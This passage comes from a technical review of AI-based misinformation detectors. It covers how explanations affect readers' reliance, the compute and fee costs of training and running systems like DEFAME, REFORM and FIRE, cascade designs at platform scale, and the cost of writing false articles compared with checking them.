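Showing readers explanations for and against a claim raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. By the same arithmetic as before, this improves accuracy overall only if the model is right less than about 60% of the time. The method also worked partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue both sides. In about a quarter of the responses that Si and colleagues analysed, readers relied on both explanations having reached the same answer. A stronger model could probably argue either side fluently. Even GPT-3.5 sometimes managed to by inventing a fact. For example, it ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins, when he was fifth.

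Adding the passages to the explanation did not help much more. Reading both took as long as reading the passages alone, and on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, people did worse with both (43%) than with only the passages (54%). The passages were ten paragraphs of Wikipedia, though, which is a lot to read. For an out-of-context photograph, a detector could show the 2021 original and its date beside the post, and a reader could compare them in seconds. None of these experiments tested that, and it seems the most useful thing to test next.

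Expressing uncertainty can mislead readers. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8. There were only two such headlines, so the size of the effect is doubtful, but readers may take "I can't confirm this" as a sign that the story is plausible. Confidence scores can also confuse people. In one example from *Show me the evidence*, the system judged a claim false "with 31% certainty". A reader who took this as a probability would conclude that the claim was probably not false.

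Another approach has readers do some of the reasoning themselves. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI system turned its explanations into questions. People spotted flawed logic better with these questions than with ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. Danry and colleagues also cite a study of food choices in which limiting access to the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, though people found this more tiring. A fact-checker might accept that effort on a disputed post, but someone scrolling through a feed probably would not.

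Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and the raw passages when it is likely to be wrong. The detector would need a reliable estimate of its own errors to do this. SAFE-MR attempts to provide one by separately scoring whether the evidence is sufficient, but nobody has yet tested such a score on readers.

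## What it costs to train and run a detector

A detector has to run a reverse image search, open the pages it returns and have a model read them before it can show a reader the 2021 photograph beside the flood post. A platform pays for those steps for every post it checks. Training is a one-off cost, and developers keep it down by changing only a small part of an existing model.

### Training with LoRA

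LoRA, the method behind MIC and several other detectors, leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. If the large matrix takes in $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers and puts out $d_{\text{out}}$, and the thin ones have rank $r$, the number of trained parameters is

$$r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$$

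At $r = 64$, the rank MIC uses, a low-rank adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 parameters, or 3.1% of the matrix's 16,777,216. For a square matrix of width $d$ the share is $2r/d$, so at the same rank the saving is smaller in smaller models. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the adapter would have 6.25% as many parameters as the matrix.

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. At the usual two bytes, the 13 billion parameters of a language model like the one in SNIFFER or TRUST-VL take 26 GB. Training all of them with the common optimiser Adam requires storing the weight, its gradient and two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes each, these take 16 bytes per parameter, or 208 GB for the whole model. If LoRA trains 3.1% as many parameters, the fixed weights still take 26 GB, but the trained part adds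 only about 6.5 GB. Both training estimates leave out the intermediate results stored for every token, which take more memory as the number and size of the pictures increase.

Training can require a lot of memory beyond the model's weights. Zeng and colleagues trained MIC on eight GPUs with 64 GB of memory each, although the weights of its four-billion-parameter model take up only about 8 GB. Copies of the model on each GPU, batches of images and the eight answers that GRPO samples per claim probably took up much of the rest.

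LoRA saves more memory than time, because every example must still pass through all the fixed weights. Wang and colleagues compared the speed of their detector, REFORM, with other detectors on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. FKA-Owl, which trains only 34 million of its 6.8 billion parameters, processed 1.25 posts a second in training. HAMMER, which trains 228 million of its 441 million, processed 29, and REFORM, which trains all of its 376 million, processed 4.68. At those speeds, one pass over REFORM's full dataset of 704,456 posts would take under 7 hours for HAMMER, 42 hours for REFORM and six and a half days for FKA-Owl.

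None of this is expensive compared with the fees below. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a study of cheaper text fact-checking, puts the rental of a comparable GPU at $0.79 an hour. At that price, the single pass would cost about $33 for REFORM and $124 for FKA-Owl. Real training would cost several times more because it takes several passes and many failed trials.

GRPO adds to the computation needed for training, since the model has to write several complete answers for each example before it can learn from it. Wang and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8 and 12 answers. The model learned fastest at first with 12, but training became unstable, and with 4 it scored lower throughout. It did best with 8, peaking after 2,600 to 2,800 training steps.

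### Producing and checking the training explanations

A model with 30 billion parameters wrote a reason for each of REFORM's 704,456 posts. The reasons were most often around 130 tokens long, which gives a total of roughly 92 million tokens. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) lists GPT-4o's output price as $10 per million tokens, so writing the reasons with GPT-4o would cost about $900, plus the fee for reading the posts.

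Human checking costs far more. People audited 350 of the reasons, or 0.05%. If it took a minute to read each reason and compare it with its picture, auditing all of them would take about 11,700 hours, or six and a half years of full-time work, so developers check only a sample.

Planting the errors makes the labels cheaper. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) did this for a text-only model that compares a claim with a source document. A language model writes an accurate claim from each document, then nine versions with a different kind of error in each. The type of error is known in advance and the correction is the original sentence, so nobody has to write either. This produced 15,660 training examples with evidence and justifications. Annotators examined 100 and agreed with 95% of the planted errors. If the same rate holds for the rest, nearly 800 examples are faulty.

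The best model trained on this data had a balanced accuracy of 92.3% on the team's own benchmark, where GPT-5 scored 49.1%. On FRANK, an older collection of errors in summaries, the model scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%. As with MIC, much of the large lead on the team's benchmark probably comes from learning how its errors were made. Still, matching GPT-5 on another team's benchmark is a good result for a small model trained on 15,660 automatically generated examples.

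### The price of one check

The cost of checking a post with a paid model is

$$C = n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}} + n_{\text{search}}\,p_{\text{search}} + n_{\text{page}}\,p_{\text{page}}$$

where each $n$ is a quantity (tokens read, tokens written, searches, pages downloaded) and each $p$ its price. DEFAME with GPT-4o reads 48,000 tokens per claim on VERITE and writes 921. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that is $0.12 + $0.009, or about 13 cents, which is the fee that Braun and colleagues reported in 2025. The searches added less than a cent.

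Braun and colleagues measured the same quantities with other models inside DEFAME. The times are rough, because other programs were using the same machines.

| Model | Time per claim | Model fee | Tokens read | Tokens written | Accuracy on VERITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, GPT-4o | 4 min 14 s | 13¢ | 48,000 | 921 | 83.9% |
| DEFAME, GPT-4o mini | 3 min 13 s | under 1¢ | 54,000 | 1,300 | 67.1% |
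| DEFAME, LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 1 min 23 s | own GPUs | 14,000 | 794 | 59.3% |
| DEFAME, Llama 4 Scout | 18 min 2 s | own GPUs | 21,000 | 1,325 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o alone, no search | 6 s | under 1¢ | 2,200 | 67 | 78.7% |

GPT-4o mini cut the fee by more than 90%, but it scored 67.1%, barely above the 66% a detector would get by always answering "false". LLaVA-OneVision was fast only because it often misformatted its tool requests, so fewer searches ran. Llama 4 Scout was slow partly because the team had done nothing to speed it up.

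In this table, GPT-4o alone costs only about 0.6 cents and takes about six seconds. The extra 12 cents are most worthwhile for new posts, where search roughly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy.

Reverse image search accounts for much of DEFAME's cost. Without it, DEFAME read 28,000 tokens instead of 48,000 and cost 8 cents, but its accuracy on VERITE fell by ten points. Planning also saves money. When Braun and colleagues replaced it with a fixed schedule that ran every tool once, DEFAME read 70,000 tokens, took about a minute longer and was slightly less accurate.

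Ullrich and Drchal's system, which came third in the AVerImaTeC competition, reads much less. They reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.1 read an average of 11,000 tokens per claim and wrote 1,150, for 1.3 cents. They used OpenAI's Batch API, which charges less for requests that can wait up to a day, so a platform that needs an answer within minutes would pay more. The reverse image search adds 0.3 cents per picture. Downloading the pages it finds can cost more than everything else, since nine pages at 0.6 cents each come to 5.4 cents, which would bring the total to about 7 cents. Ullrich and Drchal recommend a free downloading tool instead, and their system handled its output without noticeable problems.

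### Why pictures, videos and agents use more tokens

Most of the cost of running a detector that searches for evidence comes from its input. DEFAME's output, including its reasoning and explanation, costs less than a cent, while processing the pages and images it reads costs 12 cents.

High-resolution pictures use more tokens. The open model LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 visual tokens, and its successor LLaVA-NeXT can use 2,880. The model's attention step compares every token with every other, so five times as many tokens need about 25 times as many comparisons. DEFAME also keeps up to 32 pictures from each web page it opens.

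A video's token count is the number of tokens per frame times the number of frames. Sampling a one-minute clip at one frame per second produces 15,360 tokens at 256 per frame, or 172,800 at 2,880 per frame. At GPT-4o's input price, reading the clip once would cost about 4 cents in the first case and 43 cents in the second. Most video detectors sample far fewer frames. 3MFact's seven frames would need only 1,792 tokens at 256 each, but a detector that samples so few could miss a road sign that is legible for only one second.

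Agents pay for the same text repeatedly, because each call to the model includes everything found so far. If the first call reads $P$ tokens and each step adds $s$, then $n$ calls read

$$nP + s\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With $P = 2{,}000$ and $s = 1{,}000$, five calls read 20,000 tokens. Twenty-four calls, the limit for EviScene's tool actions, would read 324,000, at a cost of 81 cents at GPT-4o's price. Many providers discount text that repeats from an earlier call, which softens the increase but doesn't remove it.

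Checking text claims against a fixed set of pages is much cheaper. When Chen, He and Li ran DEFAME with GPT-4o on AVeriTeC in 2026, it read about 3,000 tokens per claim and took 43 seconds. Each claim cost 1.1 cents, a twelfth of what the same system and model cost on VERITE. A cost per claim therefore means little without knowing the kind of claim and the source of the evidence.

### Dropping image tokens

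Discarding or merging visual tokens before the language model processes them can reduce computation. Cho, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference*, measured the savings and losses on general questions about pictures, not on misinformation.

Cutting LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens from 576 to 64 reduced the time it took to answer a set of questions from 6 minutes 5 seconds to 3 minutes 43 seconds. The 89% cut in tokens saved only 39% of the time because the model still has to encode the picture, read the question and write the answer.

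Cutting visual tokens can also make a model more likely to report things that aren't in the image. A model's attention weights always add up to one, so when most of the visual tokens are removed, much of their weight moves to the text and the model relies more on the words. One recent reduction method lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE, a test for invented objects, from 85.9 to 76.8. Cho and colleagues merged tokens more carefully and raised the weight of the remaining visual tokens, which brought the score back to 84.9.

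Their correction does not bring back small lettering. They also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, on questions that require reading text in a picture. It scored 77.7 with all its visual tokens. Depending on the method, it scored 70.0 to 73.8 with a third of them and 56.4 to 64.9 with a ninth. Token reduction loses details like a shop sign in Japanese, which would be the quickest clue that the flood photograph doesn't show Nepal. A platform might reasonably use reduced pictures to decide which posts to check more closely, then give the model the full picture for the verdict.

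### Leaving out the explanation

For a small detector that doesn't search, writing the explanation takes most of the running time. REFORM judges 13.17 posts a second on an RTX 4090 when it returns only a label, and 1.03 when it also writes an explanation. The model generates tokens one at a time, and a label takes fewer than 20 while an explanation takes around 130.

REFORM loses no accuracy in the fast mode, because its written reason has no influence on its verdict. MIC's reasoning can affect its verdict, so skipping it could change the answer. Developers therefore have to choose between explanations they can skip without changing the verdict and explanations that could be faithful.

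Leaving out the explanation saves little money in a search-based detector. All of DEFAME's output costs less than a cent, so removing the justification would save a fraction of that and leave the reader without links.

### Searching only when unsure

To save on searches, Xie and colleagues' system, FIRE, lets the model answer from memory if it is confident. Otherwise, the model writes one search query at a time until it is confident or reaches a limit. Compared with earlier systems, which run a fixed number of searches, FIRE cut model fees by a factor of 7.6 and search fees by a factor of 16.5 on average, with slightly better results.

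The claims came from chatbots' answers to general-knowledge questions, which a model can often check from memory. Memory is unreliable for breaking news, and a confident model might accept the flood caption without running the search that would have found Atami. Xie and colleagues considered requiring at least one search per claim to counter overconfidence. For posts with pictures, requiring one reverse image search, at 0.3 cents, seems a sensible minimum.

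### A cheaper model with better instructions

Chen, He and Li instead used a cheaper model and more tokens. They turned the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency AFP into short instruction files. Their system, SkillCheck, loads the relevant files at each step of DEFAME. The table shows results on AVeriTeC.

| System | Tokens read | Model fee | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, GPT-4o | 2,970 | 1.11¢ | 43 s | 70.8% |
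| SkillCheck, GPT-4o | 26,410 | 7.03¢ | 51 s | 74.8% |
| DEFAME, GPT-4o mini | 2,890 | 0.07¢ | 43 s | 69.4% |
| SkillCheck, GPT-4o mini | 26,750 | 0.43¢ | 53 s | 74.2% |

The instructions multiplied the fee by about six for both models. GPT-4o mini with the instructions still cost 61% less than GPT-4o without them and was 3.4 points more accurate.

On the open web, the instructions did not make up for using GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. On the 199 claims in ClaimReview2024+ with a known date, GPT-4o mini scored 46.7% with the instructions, while GPT-4o scored 54.5% without them. The instructions raised every model's score there by 5.6 to 7.0 points. The best result, 62.9%, came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, with the instructions. AVeriTeC supplies the evidence in a limited collection, so a cheap model that does well there may still struggle to find and interpret pages on the open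 web.

The price of a given model can stay the same for a long time. The GPT-4o prices that Chen, He and Li used in October 2026 also reproduce DEFAME's fee from 2025. Most of the savings come when a cheaper model becomes good enough for the task.

### Open models and paid ones

A platform or newsroom can also run an open model on its own hardware. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) adapts DEFAME's stages to Qwen3-4B, which needs about 8 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary gaming card. The system reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC with live web search. Checking a claim took 79 seconds on one such card, the RTX 4070, and 66 seconds on an H100, a far more expensive data-centre card. Qwen3-32B, eight times the size, took 127 seconds on the H100 and was no more accurate on a sample of 100 claims.

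Putta and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini through the paid interface. It took 32 seconds but got only 67% of the same 100 claims right. They had tuned their prompts for the Qwen models, so the result reflects the prompts more than o4-mini's ability.

A model with free weights isn't necessarily cheap to run. At $0.79 an hour, 79 seconds of GPU time costs about 1.7 cents, more than the fee for running DEFAME with GPT-4o on the same benchmark. In November 2024, Xie and colleagues compared both options on 631 text claims. The table gives total costs, and F1 for recognising the false claims.

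| Model in FIRE | Model cost | Search cost | F1, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.19 | $0.44 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | $10.45 | $1.47 | 0.66 |
| o1-preview | $145.66 | $0.80 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (rented GPU) | $3.95 | $2.27 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B (rented GPU) | $1.84 | $1.22 | 0.50 |

The rented Llama model cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini and did worse. A large provider fills its GPUs with many customers' requests at once, while a small user who checks one claim at a time pays for idle capacity. Running an open model makes most sense for someone with a steady stream of posts, or with material that cannot be sent to an outside provider. The strongest model, o1-preview, cost 766 times as much as GPT-4o mini for a gain of only 0.02.

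### A million posts a day

Braun and colleagues suggest that social media may carry millions of claims a day or more. At 13 cents per check, running DEFAME on one million posts a day would cost $130,000 daily. Each check takes 4 minutes 14 seconds, so about 2,900 would have to run at the same time.

The obvious saving is a cascade, in which a cheap detector looks at every post and passes only the suspicious ones to the expensive detector. Every post incurs the cheap cost and a share $f$ also incurs the expensive one, so the average cost per post is

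$$C = c_{\text{small}} + f\,c_{\text{large}}$$

The cascade catches a false post only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags a share $r_1$ of the false posts, and the second flags a share $r_2$ of those it receives, the cascade catches

$$r = r_1 \times r_2$$

The share of true posts that both stages wrongly flag multiplies in the same way.

Suppose 1 post in 100 is false and the first stage passes on 90% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones. Then $f$, the share of posts passed on, is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.8%. REFORM's label-only speed on a $0.79-an-hour GPU gives a realistic cost for the cheap first stage of about $17 per million posts. Suppose also that the second stage costs 13 cents and flags 80% of the false posts and 20% of the true ones, regardless of which posts the first stage passes on.

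| Per million posts | Second stage alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that get the expensive check | 1,000,000 | 108,000 |
| Model fees | $130,000 | about $14,000 |
| False posts caught, of 10,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 198,000 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3.9% | 26.7% |

The cascade costs about a ninth as much, and its flags are right about seven times as often, but it misses 800 more false posts. The real gain would be smaller, because the second stage will often flag the same true posts as the first.

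The choice of first stage matters more than these numbers show, because a cascade can catch only what that stage flags. Papadopoulos and colleagues' similarity classifier costs very little to run, but it misses most miscaptioned photographs. With it as the first stage, even a perfect second stage would catch no more than 12.4% of those in VERITE. A reverse image search on every post would cost about $3,000 per million images and would probably be a better first stage for out-of-context images, but it would still need an automatic way to decide which results are suspicious.

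People also have to read the flags. Readers in the text-only experiment by Si and colleagues took about a minute per claim with an explanation. At that pace, the cascade's 27,000 flags would take 450 hours, or a full working day for 56 people, and the 206,000 flags from the second stage alone would take 429 people a day. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, reading the cascade's flags would cost $13,500, about as much as its model fees, so reducing false alarms would save more than the fees alone suggest.

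Braun and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that a professional fact-checker needs about a working day to debunk a claim and write the article. DEFAME takes four minutes, which is more than a hundred times faster. However, Braun and colleagues write that its reports don't yet match the quality of human work, and they recommend using it as an assistant.

### Writing a falsehood and checking it

Producing a false article is usually much cheaper than checking it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted seven language models to write misleading, text-only news articles and had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the articles with web search. The table gives average costs per article in US cents, as of September 2026.

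| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average of all seven | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The checking cost hardly depends on which model wrote the article, so the ratio mostly reflects how cheap the writer is.

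Web searches account for about two thirds of the average cost of a check, 11.46 of 17.86 cents. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, which implies four or five searches per article. Xie and colleagues paid about 0.1 cents per search in 2024. At that price, the average check would cost about 6.9 cents, with searches making up 7%. The average ratio of checking cost to writing cost would fall from 12.4 to about 4.7, and the highest from 169 to about 60. Checking would still cost more than writing, but the ratio of over 100 depends on the price of a search. The 6.4 cents for the model is also approximate, because Huang and colleagues estimated it from the length of the model's transcripts.

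Falsehoods that are cheap to produce could also make a cascade much more expensive to run. Many of the articles named real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside invented experts, and Huang and colleagues argue that fact-checkers are likely to prioritize such articles. If someone flooded the example platform with posts like these and raised the share passed to the second stage from 10.8% to 50%, the daily model fees would rise from $14,000 to $65,000.

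An out-of-context photograph costs its poster nothing to make, so the cost of checking it cannot be expressed as a multiple of the cost of making it. It is one of the cheaper falsehoods to check if a single reverse image search finds the original. Harm grows with the number of views, but a platform has to pay for only one check per falsehood. The Facebook post with the Atami footage had more than 360,000 views. A platform that stored the result of one 13-cent check could apply it to every later copy, if it could recognise mirrored versions of the footage.
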